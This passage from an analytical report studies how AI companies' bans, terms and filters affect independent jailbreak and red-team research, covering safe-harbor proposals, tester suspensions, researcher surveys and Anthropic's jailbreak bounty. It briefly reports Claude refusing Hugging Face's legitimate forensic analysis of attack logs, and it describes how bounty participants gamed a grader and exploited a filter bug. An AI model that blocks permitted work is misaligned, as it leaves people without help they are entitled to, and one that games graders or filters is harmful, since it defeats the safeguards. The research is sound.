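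Other companies also require permission. Google's terms that took effect in May 2024 banned jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection except within its own safety and bug-testing programmes. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX, told users in its 2025 acceptable use policy not to get around safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had the company's permission. The social network X, where people can use Grok, banned jailbreaking in terms that took effect in January 2026.

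Meta was unusual in 2024 because anyone could download its Llama models and attack them on their own computer, where Meta had no account to close. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so much red-teaming at the time focused on Llama. Meta could still withdraw a researcher's right to use the model.

### Reasons and appeals, 2024 and now

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024.

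| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, then some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Google | None listed | No | In part | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Attacks allowed, but no legal promise | No | No | No |
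| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

Security research here means the traditional kind, such as finding a way into someone else's account. A researcher who got a model to write hate speech or explain a weapon was mostly unprotected. Even for security research, Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith.

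After seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The researchers welcomed this but thought the scope was still ambiguous.

OpenAI's current rules make the position less clear. OpenAI welcomes good-faith hackers on its vulnerability disclosure page and leaves the detailed rules to its bug bounty. In March 2026 it added a public bounty for safety problems, which accepts prompt injections that work at least half the time but excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns. Its policy on assigning public identifiers to software flaws also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI encourages people to report them through other channels. OpenAI does not give academics permission in any of these documents to jailbreak a model on their own initiative, and its usage policy seems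 to forbid it.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Anthropic. The company now has an appeal form, and some appeals succeed. OpenAI handles appeals through its support team. Neither company promises in these documents to tell a user which prompt broke which rule. A tester who has sent 300 hostile prompts and doesn't know which ones caused the ban will find it hard to argue that they were research. Neither company lists good-faith research as a ground for restoring an account.

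Two details of Anthropic's enforcement could affect research groups more than individuals. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account. If one student in a laboratory runs attacks and nine others use the same account for something else, her prompts count against all ten. Anthropic also lets banned users export their data but may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. A tester who kept no logs could then lose the record of her failed attempts, which is needed to calculate an attack success rate.

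### The legal promise and the technical promise

Longpre and colleagues worry about two American laws as well as the companies' contracts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorization, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits over the circumvention of technical protections on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues point out that when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A doctoral student facing that allegation probably couldn't afford the lawyers that a newspaper can.

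Under the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized under the first law and bring no claims under the second. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research and, if someone else sued the researcher, make it known that she had acted in good faith. They consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith, so a researcher accused of breaking the rules could defend her conduct in court.

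But a company can't waive criminal law. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries even if the purpose is to test a filter, and only governments can change that. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments issue guidance, as the US Justice Department did in 2022 when it announced that prosecutors shouldn't charge people under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research.

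A researcher with a legal safe harbor can still lose her account. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would therefore make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it penalized by mistake. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might be against its interests.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If they came across someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would usually keep a flaw confidential for a set period, typically 90 days, so that the company could fix it.

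The company would still have to distinguish researchers from attackers, and Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In the first, outside bodies such as universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each body gets its own access keys to the model, decides who may use them and answers for any misuse. The University of Michigan has served as a similar intermediary in social media research, for independent access to Meta's user data. In the second, the company suspends accounts as usual but offers a transparent appeal, ideally decided by an independent reviewer within about 30 days.

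They also sketch a combination of the two. Before starting, a researcher registers her name, institution, access key, topic and timetable. If the company's software later flags her account, staff look for her registration and can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, they check whether she belongs to a recognized institution, whether the flagged prompts match her stated topic and dates, and whether she has followed the disclosure rules. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account and contact her supervisor.

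This would solve much of the problem for a university group but less of it for an amateur with no institution, and amateurs may matter a great deal. A few individuals found the most general attacks in the Gray Swan competition, and requiring a letter from a department head might have kept out some people like them.

### Impostors and dangerous answers

One objection is that attackers will pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, not what they call themselves. Someone who steals data or sells a jailbreak has broken the rules and loses the protection once anyone investigates.

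I find no fault with that reply for lawsuits, which always come afterwards.

 

It works less well for account bans. If a company finishes a review before suspending someone, an impostor may get the answers he wants in the meantime. Advance registration reduces this risk, because a criminal would have to invent a study, an institution and a supervisor, or steal a researcher's access key, and buying a stolen ordinary account is probably easier.

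A second objection is that some answers are dangerous whoever asks for them. If a jailbreak produces working instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, someone could steal them from the researcher's laptop, however good her intentions. Companies have partly addressed this risk. According to Longpre and colleagues, Cohere allowed adversarial attacks in 2024 as long as testers reported violating outputs immediately and used them only to document the attack. For its private biology bounty, OpenAI selects applicants, has them sign a non-disclosure agreement and gives them a fixed challenge.

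A company can promise not to close a tester's account and still keep every filter running, so that the tester sees only what gets past the filters. The second objection then applies only to attacks that succeed, and its strength depends on the subject. It is a strong reason to restrict tests on biological weapons to vetted people, but almost no reason to restrict tests of a prompt injection that makes an assistant forward e-mails from a dummy inbox.

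Longpre and colleagues concede that their proposal needs to engage more fully with counterarguments and that the trade-offs need more empirical study. Nobody seems to have measured how often impostors would abuse such a scheme, so both sides rely largely on what seems plausible.

### The Copyright Office's decision

Longpre and colleagues reported that hundreds of researchers and advocates signed an open letter accompanying the proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had co-written the proposal, then made the case to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). They argued that companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws, and that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

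The first official test concerned copyright law. Section 1201 generally prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and the government considers temporary exemptions every three years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access* (2024). Supporters wanted an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including work on biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs. In a joint letter, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) cited the number of signatures on the open letter as evidence that the lack of clear legal protection was probably deterring research.

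The government refused the exemption in October 2024. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says it found too little evidence that section 1201 significantly deterred researchers. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, also thought the law was not the source of the problem, because the harms that supporters described "arise from third-party control of online platforms", as quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address them. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

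Even so, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the Hacking Policy Council was pleased with the clarification it received from the Office. The council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that techniques for testing AI trustworthiness don't violate section 1201. Researchers therefore have less reason to fear that law. But if Perlmutter was right that the obstacle is the companies' control of their platforms, an exemption wouldn't have stopped companies from suspending researchers' accounts.

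Hundreds of signatures show that many people in the field were worried, but not how many studies they abandoned, or whether the reason was copyright law, a contract or the risk of a ban.

### Flaw reports, HackerOne and the EU code

In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and a larger group, widened the proposal. It called for researchers to report flaws in a standard format, for companies to run disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a legal safe harbor, and for a shared system to pass reports to every company affected. The shared system addresses a problem that ordinary bug bounties handle badly. A jailbreak found on one model may work on several others, but a researcher who reports it to one company has no easy way to warn the rest.

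HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January, a ready-made legal promise for organisations to adopt. It extends the company's earlier safe harbor for security research to AI, and CyberScoop reported that it covers AI safety and unintended outputs. That is much closer to what jailbreak testers need than the security-only promises of 2024. However, a company that collects jailbreak reports through HackerOne hasn't necessarily adopted it.

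Disagreements over good faith may also be harder to settle for AI. HackerOne tells the two sides, under its older framework, to look to common best practices in security research. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that people who test AI models had no such shared practices. Testers differed on whether to notify a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts that worked.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, comes closer to a technical safe harbor. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators adequate free access to their models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing their findings. Closing an evaluator's account would seem to count as technical retaliation. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use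 their findings to make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but Meta declined. The code is voluntary, and its promise most naturally covers evaluators a company has accepted through an application process. Someone who attacks the model from an ordinary account probably can't rely on it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI offers outsiders even less, since its whistleblower protection is for employees.

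### Vetted access for security and biology

Companies have put more visible effort into programmes that give specialists looser safeguards. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three levels since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and individuals can apply with a government ID. Red Team Access covers authorized break-in tests and exploit development, but only for organisations, with at most 75 approved users each. Specialized Access, limited to 25 users, is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews every application for this level together with the US government.

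These programmes solve a different problem from the one Longpre and colleagues described. A specialist on an approved red team may use Claude to attack her own organisation's network, but Anthropic's usage policy still applies to her in full and forbids attacks on Claude itself. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw her access "in our sole discretion" if it sees her violate its policies. The programme probably reduces mistaken blocks on security professionals, but it doesn't exempt anyone's account from enforcement for testing jailbreaks.

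OpenAI has similar arrangements. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions with existing service agreements access to a less restricted version of its services. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. It went further for the UK's AI Security Institute, selectively disabling certain mitigations and enforcement while the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards. A company can therefore switch off enforcement for chosen testers, though whom it chooses is a harder question.

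Favouritism is a reasonable worry here. Companies have an interest in picking testers who won't embarrass them, and Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. That impression came from informal conversations, and nobody has published acceptance rates that would test it.

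Anthropic's cyber programme addresses part of the complaint. It publishes its criteria, aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and lets rejected applicants try again after a week. If Anthropic can check an individual's identity that quickly for malware analysis, it could presumably do the same for people who want to test Claude for jailbreaks. Published criteria can still favour insiders. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers to get Red Team Access, and a talented amateur can't get it. Approval by universities and nonprofits would move the decision away from the company, but Longpre and colleagues admit that this would achieve little if companies accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics.

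### What safe harbors would do to reported rates

A safe harbor would change how many people test a model, how long they test it and how much they report, but not the model's resistance to any given attack. In the invented example of heavy enforcement, four testers made 50 attempts each, succeeded 0.2% of the time and reported half their successes, for 0.2 expected reports. If a legal safe harbor alone raised the share reported to 90%, expected reports would rise to 0.36. If a technical safe harbor alone brought back all 20 testers, each making 100 attempts, expected reports would rise to 2. With both safe harbors, they would rise to 3.6. In practice the effects would overlap, since some of the missing testers may have stayed away for fear of a lawsuit.

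A reader who saw reports rise from nearly none to three or four might conclude that the model had got worse, even though its success rate had stayed at 0.2%. Measured rates could also rise, but mainly rates for attacks that take persistence and rates measured per task. The figures companies publish from their own tests would stay the same at first, but might rise later if outsiders reported new attacks and the companies added them to their tests.

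Registration could also help count the people who tried and failed to jailbreak a model, which published jailbreaks don't show. A register of planned studies would at least show how many groups had set out to test a model. If companies also asked each group to record all its attempts, including the unsuccessful ones, outsiders could publish an attack success rate with a known denominator. Longpre and colleagues don't ask for attempt counts in their registration form, but adding them would take little work.

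The public would still learn of many failures late. With a 90-day confidentiality period, a jailbreak reported on the day GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 could stay secret until after OpenAI released Astra's successor in November, leaving Astra with a clean public record for as long as it was the newest model.

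## What suspended and deterred testers report

The researchers who asked AI companies for safe harbors in 2024 argued partly from experience, because they or their colleagues had lost accounts while testing models. Since then, more people have described bans and warnings. Some were testing an AI model, but others were using one as a tool for work that the company's monitoring software wrongly flagged as an attack. The table marks which cases involved testing, because a ban directly reduces the number of failures found only if the banned person was looking for them.

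| Who | Date | What happened | Outcome | Testing a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Southen, artist | Winter 2023–24 | Midjourney banned him three times | Cost him nearly $300 | Yes |
| Marco Figueroa, Mozilla | September 2024 | OpenAI threatened to withdraw his access to a new model | Warning only | Yes |
| Pliny, jailbreaker | 1 April 2025 | OpenAI banned him | OpenAI soon restored the account and apologized | Yes |
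| Reddit's ChatGPT jailbreak forum | December 2025 | Reddit removed it | Members began moving to Discord | It published jailbreaks |
| Unnamed Codex user | Reported 12 October 2026 | OpenAI banned a four-year-old account | No reported reversal | No |
| @log4j, security researcher | 23 October 2026 | OpenAI banned him for "cyber abuse" | OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologized | No |
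| Unnamed developer | Reported 2 November 2026 | OpenAI sent a "cyber abuse" warning | Warning only | No |

### Bans and warnings for testers

Southen found that Midjourney, a text-to-image generator, would produce near-copies of copyrighted pictures in response to simple prompts. He was testing the model but not jailbreaking it, because he didn't need to get around a safeguard. He told VentureBeat that Midjourney first banned him within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results. Midjourney gave no warning or reason, according to the paper he co-wrote with Longpre and colleagues, so he couldn't tell whether it objected to his prompts or to the publicity.

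Midjourney also changed its terms of service to warn that if users knowingly infringed someone's copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still published what Southen had already found, in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. But the bans made further tests more expensive, and anyone who read the new terms had reason to fear a lawsuit as well as a ban.

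Figueroa's case began when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI shows users only a summary of that reasoning, and people immediately tried jailbreaks and prompt injections to see the full version. OpenAI e-mailed some of them, telling them to "halt this activity" or lose access to the model, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*. Figueroa complained that his jailbreaks, which he meant as research, had put him "on the get banned list". He wrote that he had been too absorbed in red-teaming to notice the e-mail, so the threat can't have deterred him at first.

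Futurism reported that some users blamed the warnings on the phrase "reasoning trace", while others thought the word "reasoning" was enough. If people don't know which words trigger a warning, the cautious ones will probably avoid the whole subject. OpenAI also acknowledged that hiding the reasoning helped it keep a competitive advantage, so at least some of these warnings protected a trade secret. Those warnings are harder to defend as protecting the public than a ban for asking about weapons.

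Pliny, who publishes jailbreaks under a pseudonym, is probably the best-known person to lose an account for this kind of work. OpenAI banned him on 1 April 2025, but soon reinstated him and apologized. The ban was too short to have hidden much about the models' safety. Its effect on less famous jailbreakers is harder to judge, because they may have concluded either that OpenAI tolerates jailbreaking or that it made an exception for Pliny.

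Reddit's removal of its ChatGPT jailbreak forum affected far more people, but in a different way. PiunikaWeb reported that the forum had more than 229,000 users and that Reddit cited its Rule 8, which usually covers interference with normal use of the site. One user said the forum had received no warning. PiunikaWeb said the removal looked coordinated because X was banning jailbreaking and GitHub was taking down repositories at about the same time, but it gave no evidence that the companies had acted together.

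Members could keep testing after Reddit closed the forum, since no one lost a ChatGPT account because of it. But they had one fewer place to publish, and outsiders can't search a Discord server as easily as a public forum. AI companies that watch social media for new jailbreaks also lost a convenient source. But many members presumably wanted to use jailbreaks rather than study them, and the removal may have slowed the spread of working methods to people who would misuse them. The membership figure of 229,000 doesn't show how many people were testing, since most members of a large forum only read it.

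### Reverse engineering and the cyber filters

The three cases from autumn 2026 involved ordinary technical work. At least two of the three users were reverse engineering, which means taking a product's software apart to learn how it works. A new tool called Reverse Engineer Anything let people use an AI coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract and read a device's software. Owners used it to remove advertising from smart televisions and to revive gadgets their makers had abandoned, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026).

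@log4j took apart the software of his own 2025 Samsung television and published a write-up. Two days later OpenAI closed his account, which held about $500 in credit. He said he had never used the account to find vulnerabilities or write exploits. The ban caused an outcry online. On 3 November OpenAI wrote to him that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听*, an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026).

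Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, said on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. He attributed the errors to "difficult decision boundaries". VPNLab.io noted that, as of 10 November, OpenAI had not said how many accounts were affected.

These bans can't have hidden any jailbreaks, because nobody was attacking a model. They do show how easily monitoring software mistakes harmless work for an attack, as OpenAI's did when @log4j was studying his own television. A jailbreak tester's account looks much more suspicious than his did, since she asks for exploits or weapons instructions, so the software will probably have trouble identifying her as a researcher.

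Claude users reported refusals rather than bans. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that neither company officially forbids reverse engineering, but both run classifiers that react to the analysis of compiled programs. If a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable or Opus 5.5 as cyber-related, Claude Code reruns it on an older model, Opus 4.8, and stays there until the user switches back. A tester who sent 200 attacks to Fable and missed a switch after the tenth would publish an attack success rate that mostly measured Opus 4.8 and could be too high or too low for Fable.

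Some of the people who encountered these filters moved to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. VPNLab.io reported that Matt Brown, a security researcher who analyses devices, is buying his own hardware because he finds that the big companies make random, unannounced changes to what a model may do. He discovered hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank using GLM 5.3, which he can run himself. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, the original report on the blocks, Koebler (2026) expects this kind of device hacking to depend on local and open-weight models.

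Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also had to switch models while investigating a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. It first tried Claude, but according to 凤凰网, Claude's safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack and refused many requests. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to decode the attackers' files and reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions. Another reason to run the model locally was that the stolen credentials in the logs never had to leave its systems.

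### Testimony from AI researchers

AI safety researchers had described a similar move to open-weight models in 2024. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. They gave few details apart from Southen's case, to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check how many people lost accounts, what they were testing or whether they got the accounts back.

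Because researchers need the same accounts for other work, even a small chance of a ban can outweigh the value of one risky experiment. Longpre and colleagues also report that many researchers start only after seeing someone else do similar work, and then copy the limits that person followed. One ban could therefore delay or narrow the work of researchers who were never warned themselves.

Most of the red-teaming that Longpre and colleagues knew of was on OpenAI's models, which were capable, widely used and easy to reach through an API, and on Meta's Llama, which testers could download and use without risking a ban. A count of published failures would therefore have made Llama look unusually weak even if it was no easier to break than the others. By Longpre and colleagues' count, Anthropic and Inflection offered no public API in early 2024, which would have kept many testers away even without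 bans.

Many researchers were nervous about red-teaming OpenAI's models, although Longpre and colleagues judged that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. If they are right, the number of testers suspended understates the number deterred, and a company could deter a lot of research while banning very few testers.

This testimony comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that it leaves out the people who were most deterred, which would make deterrence look rarer than it is. But the group was arguing for a change in company policy, and people who have lost an account are more likely to join such a group than people who have tested for years without trouble. That would make suspensions look more common than they are, and nobody can say which bias is larger.

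Later documents repeat the claim without adding much evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes earlier work on how companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening bans. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) also cites earlier work when it claims that AI developers have targeted researchers and that some researchers were told to redact parts of their findings. Such pressure would leave a paper public but remove the most damaging part. Because both documents rely on earlier work, the claim may rest on a single set of cases even though it appears in several places.

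### Surveys of people who find software flaws

No one seems to have surveyed a large group of AI red-teamers about how often a ban, or the fear of one, changed their work, though such a survey could settle part of the question. The closest evidence comes from security researchers, who look for flaws in ordinary software and mainly fear legal action.

In 2016, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, surveyed researchers and companies for NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) asked specifically whether legal risk had stopped people from studying a product. The newest survey, *Under Pressure* (2026), is by Doe and Whittaker, two journalists who cover security,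 one of whom uses a pseudonym.

| | NTIA | Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Doe and Whittaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 414 researchers | 110 researchers | 90 researchers, 22 journalists |
| How people were found | Press, social media, personal networks | E-mails to 1,369 people from security mailing lists | The authors' own sites, social media |
| Fear | 60% gave legal threats as a reason they might not work with a vendor | 49% had feared legal action | 44% said fear of threats had affected their work |
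| Legal threats received | Not reported | 22% | About half |
| Effect on work | 4% typically didn't reveal the flaws they found | Over 38% had avoided a target | 63% of those threatened changed nothing |

The study by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues is the most useful because they tried to avoid leading questions. They asked respondents to rate five possible reasons for not studying a product, in random order. The reasons were legal risk, an unpopular product, a lack of data, a lack of computing power and a project that would take too long. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly about legal risk as about the other reasons on average, and 14% agreed strongly only about legal risk.

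Of the respondents who had feared legal action, 53% had changed or dropped a project because of that fear, about a quarter of all respondents. More than 15 people said they had stopped work on the target. Some had already found a flaw and kept it to themselves. One "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another destroyed their notes. Others anonymously published their findings or gave them to a journalist.

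Here too, many more people had feared legal action (49%) than had received a threat (22%) or faced a lawsuit (just under 2%). Some reacted to threats by doing the opposite of what the company wanted. One respondent published after receiving a threat they thought "was meant to scare me into shutting up".

Only 8% of the people Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited ended up in the sample, and people with legal trouble to report were probably more likely to reply. If nobody who ignored the invitation had ever avoided a target, the share who had would be about 42 of 1,369, or 3%. The true share is probably well above that, but the survey can't show that it is 38%, as it was in the sample.

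The NTIA survey is more reassuring about what people do once they have found a flaw. Of its respondents, 92% generally coordinated disclosure with the company or a third party. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might lead some people to depart from their usual practice. Only 4% typically told nobody, a much smaller loss than the 50% in the invented example of heavy enforcement. However, the working group expected its sample to lean toward people with experience of disclosure, and people who keep flaws to themselves have little reason to answer a survey about reporting them. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes interviews in which some researchers said they reduced their risk by going through intermediaries or by not publishing at all.

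In Doe and Whittaker's survey, most people who received a threat carried on. After a threat from criminals, 85% of researchers left their findings unchanged, while 63% of all respondents changed nothing after a legal threat. The groups aren't identical, so the comparison is rough. The comments suggest that the difference arose partly because employers who didn't want to fight a lawsuit sometimes made the decision themselves. A university might react to a letter from an AI company in the same way, whatever its researcher wanted. Fear also changed the work of some people whom nobody had threatened. But 44% of respondents said that fear had affected their work, and that figure includes fear of criminals, so it can't be used to estimate the effect companies have.

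It isn't clear whether AI testers would be more or less easily deterred than these people. Losing an account is much less frightening than a lawsuit, but it is also much more likely, because a company can close an account in seconds without paying a lawyer. A router manufacturer, by contrast, can't take back a router that a researcher has bought. Anonymous publication probably also protects AI testers less, because the company has a copy of the conversation and may be able to match a published jailbreak to the account that produced it.

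### Asking companies for permission

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell outsiders to get authorization before they attack a model. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how well asking for permission works with makers of consumer electronics and software. Two academic and two independent security experts asked 75 companies for permission to test a product. They described the research by e-mail, and three of the four experts sent registered letters to companies that didn't reply.

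Gamero-Garrido and colleagues counted 53 cases, excluding companies that may never have received the request and conversations that the team itself ended. Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Most companies that received a request from an independent researcher never answered. Of the 15 companies that agreed, only two set no conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published results.

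The team also had trouble finding experts to send the requests. Three others agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies they dealt with or that funded their work.

AI companies may treat such requests better than the companies in the 2017 study did, since those companies were mostly unprepared for the question and some AI companies run programmes for outside researchers. But the gap between academics and independents is worrying for jailbreak research, where amateurs have found some of the most general attacks. The four experts all had strong reputations, so a talented 19-year-old with no publications would presumably do worse than 2 in 20.

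### Researchers cut off by social media platforms

Social media research is a closer comparison in one respect, because the company also controls the accounts that researchers need. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, a project that collected political ads with volunteers' help. Facebook said the project gathered data without authorization and endangered users' privacy. The researchers denied this, and the dispute became a standard example of a platform cutting off its critics. Two months later a developer, Louis Barclay, wrote that Facebook had banned him for life over a tool that helped people use the site less.

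Longpre and colleagues also cite a November 2023 report about researchers who had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. The headline figure was more than 100. Similar evidence about AI would be useful, because it would measure abandoned work and not just worry. But X also ended free access to its data that year, so some researchers may have stopped because they could no longer afford the data, even if they didn't fear a lawsuit. A count of abandoned jailbreak studies would have the same problem, because testers also give up when they run out of money, time or interest.

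Longpre and colleagues argue that AI companies have more control over outside research than social media companies do. People need an account to use the leading models, and nobody else can see the answers. A researcher banned from Facebook can still read the many posts that are public and ask volunteers what appears on their screens, but a tester banned by OpenAI can't look up what ChatGPT would have said to her next prompt. A colleague could send the prompt for her, but would risk losing their own account.

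### From deterred people to missing failures

Together, the testimony and surveys make it very likely that enforcement deters some testers. They don't show how many failures went unfound as a result. Better surveys of the same kind wouldn't show this either, because even an exact count of deterred testers would leave out what they would have tested and how often they would have found failures.

The share of researchers who say they have ever avoided a target doesn't show how much testing any one company loses. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 researchers would all test the models of 20 companies if they had nothing to fear, but 38 of them each avoid one company. A survey would give 38% whichever companies they avoided. If their choices are spread evenly, each company loses about two testers. If all 38 avoid the same company because it has a reputation for banning people, that company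 keeps only 62. If finds grow with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, as bugs did in ordinary bug bounties, an even spread would reduce finds at an average company by about 2%, while the feared company would lose about 41% of its finds.

The second case would also distort comparisons. The company that banned the most testers would have the fewest published failures, and customers might choose its model for that reason. Readers could detect this only if the surveys named companies. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues didn't name the companies they contacted, to spare them embarrassment. Longpre and colleagues named four but gave no counts.

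### Jailbreakers who keep publishing

There is also good evidence that deterrence is far from complete. Pliny had his ban reversed and went on posting jailbreaks, and he and other well-known jailbreakers often publish on the day a model comes out. In December 2025 he drew attention to X's new rule against jailbreaking. The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 also appeared in public, although Anthropic's usage policy forbids unauthorized jailbreaking. If bans were silencing most testers, far fewer jailbreaks should appear in the first week after a model's release.

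A jailbreaker who posts on release day gains followers and perhaps paid work, which may make the risk of suspension worthwhile. An apology from OpenAI probably doesn't hurt his reputation either. An academic gets less credit for speed and has more to lose from losing an account partway through a two-year project. So the continued activity of famous jailbreakers and the fears of academics are each weak evidence about the other group.

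Companies correct some of their mistakes, as OpenAI did for Pliny and @log4j. But both men had an audience, and people without one may fare worse. Anthropic reversed bans in only about 11% of appeals in the first half of 2026. Most of those appeals presumably came from people who had broken the rules, so the figure doesn't measure a wrongly banned tester's chances, but it suggests that two famous reversals at OpenAI aren't typical. Even a successful appeal takes time. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest flagship for only about two months, so a tester who lost 11 days of that would have lost a good part of her chance to report failures when they mattered most.

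Release-day jailbreaks are also, almost by definition, quick to find. Someone who finds a weakness in an evening may publish it before any review of the account is finished. But one universal jailbreak against Anthropic's filters took 100 hours of work. Work that long means sending hostile prompts for weeks, and OpenAI's monitoring looks for repeated attempts.

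## What bug bounties and public attack competitions have found

Bug bounties and attack competitions let people do this sort of long, hostile work with a company's consent. Participants attack a system the organiser has set up for them, or identify themselves in advance, and normally don't have to worry about a ban. For its security bounty, Anthropic requires researchers to open accounts with a HackerOne e-mail address and supply their HackerOne name, which should help its staff recognise them.

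Participants in these programmes can keep trying after repeated refusals, so if bans were hiding most failures, the programmes should find a lot of them. They are an imperfect test because they also pay people, attract skilled attackers and often use filters that ordinary customers don't get.

### Anthropic's invited bounty and public demo

In February 2025 Anthropic published the results of a bounty for universal jailbreaks. It had invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. They attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, which was protected by prototype filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Everyone got the same ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

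According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic judged whether answers were detailed enough to count by comparing them with those of a model without safety training. It turned the main points of that model's answers into a marking scheme, which an AI model used to grade the answers participants extracted. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unrestricted model's. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

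Participants sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six of them. When Anthropic required answers as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five. Anthropic estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

Many of these people might have lost access within two months if they had used ordinary accounts. Anthropic counted participants as active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked them at least three times. Anthropic noted that in real use it could look for users who repeatedly set off the filters and investigate them, and active participants had behaved much like those users.

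The count of zero leaves out one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic excluded it because it found that a bug had let through up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) after the filter flagged an answer. That makes sense for a test of the filters, but a criminal could have used the bug too. The prototype was also far too strict to sell, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

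The partial successes, however, were probably less serious than they look. Many of the best reports exploited the marking scheme. Some participants got the model to write very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points, and others reworded a question until it was nearly harmless.

Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader that gave immediate results. Participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on them. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

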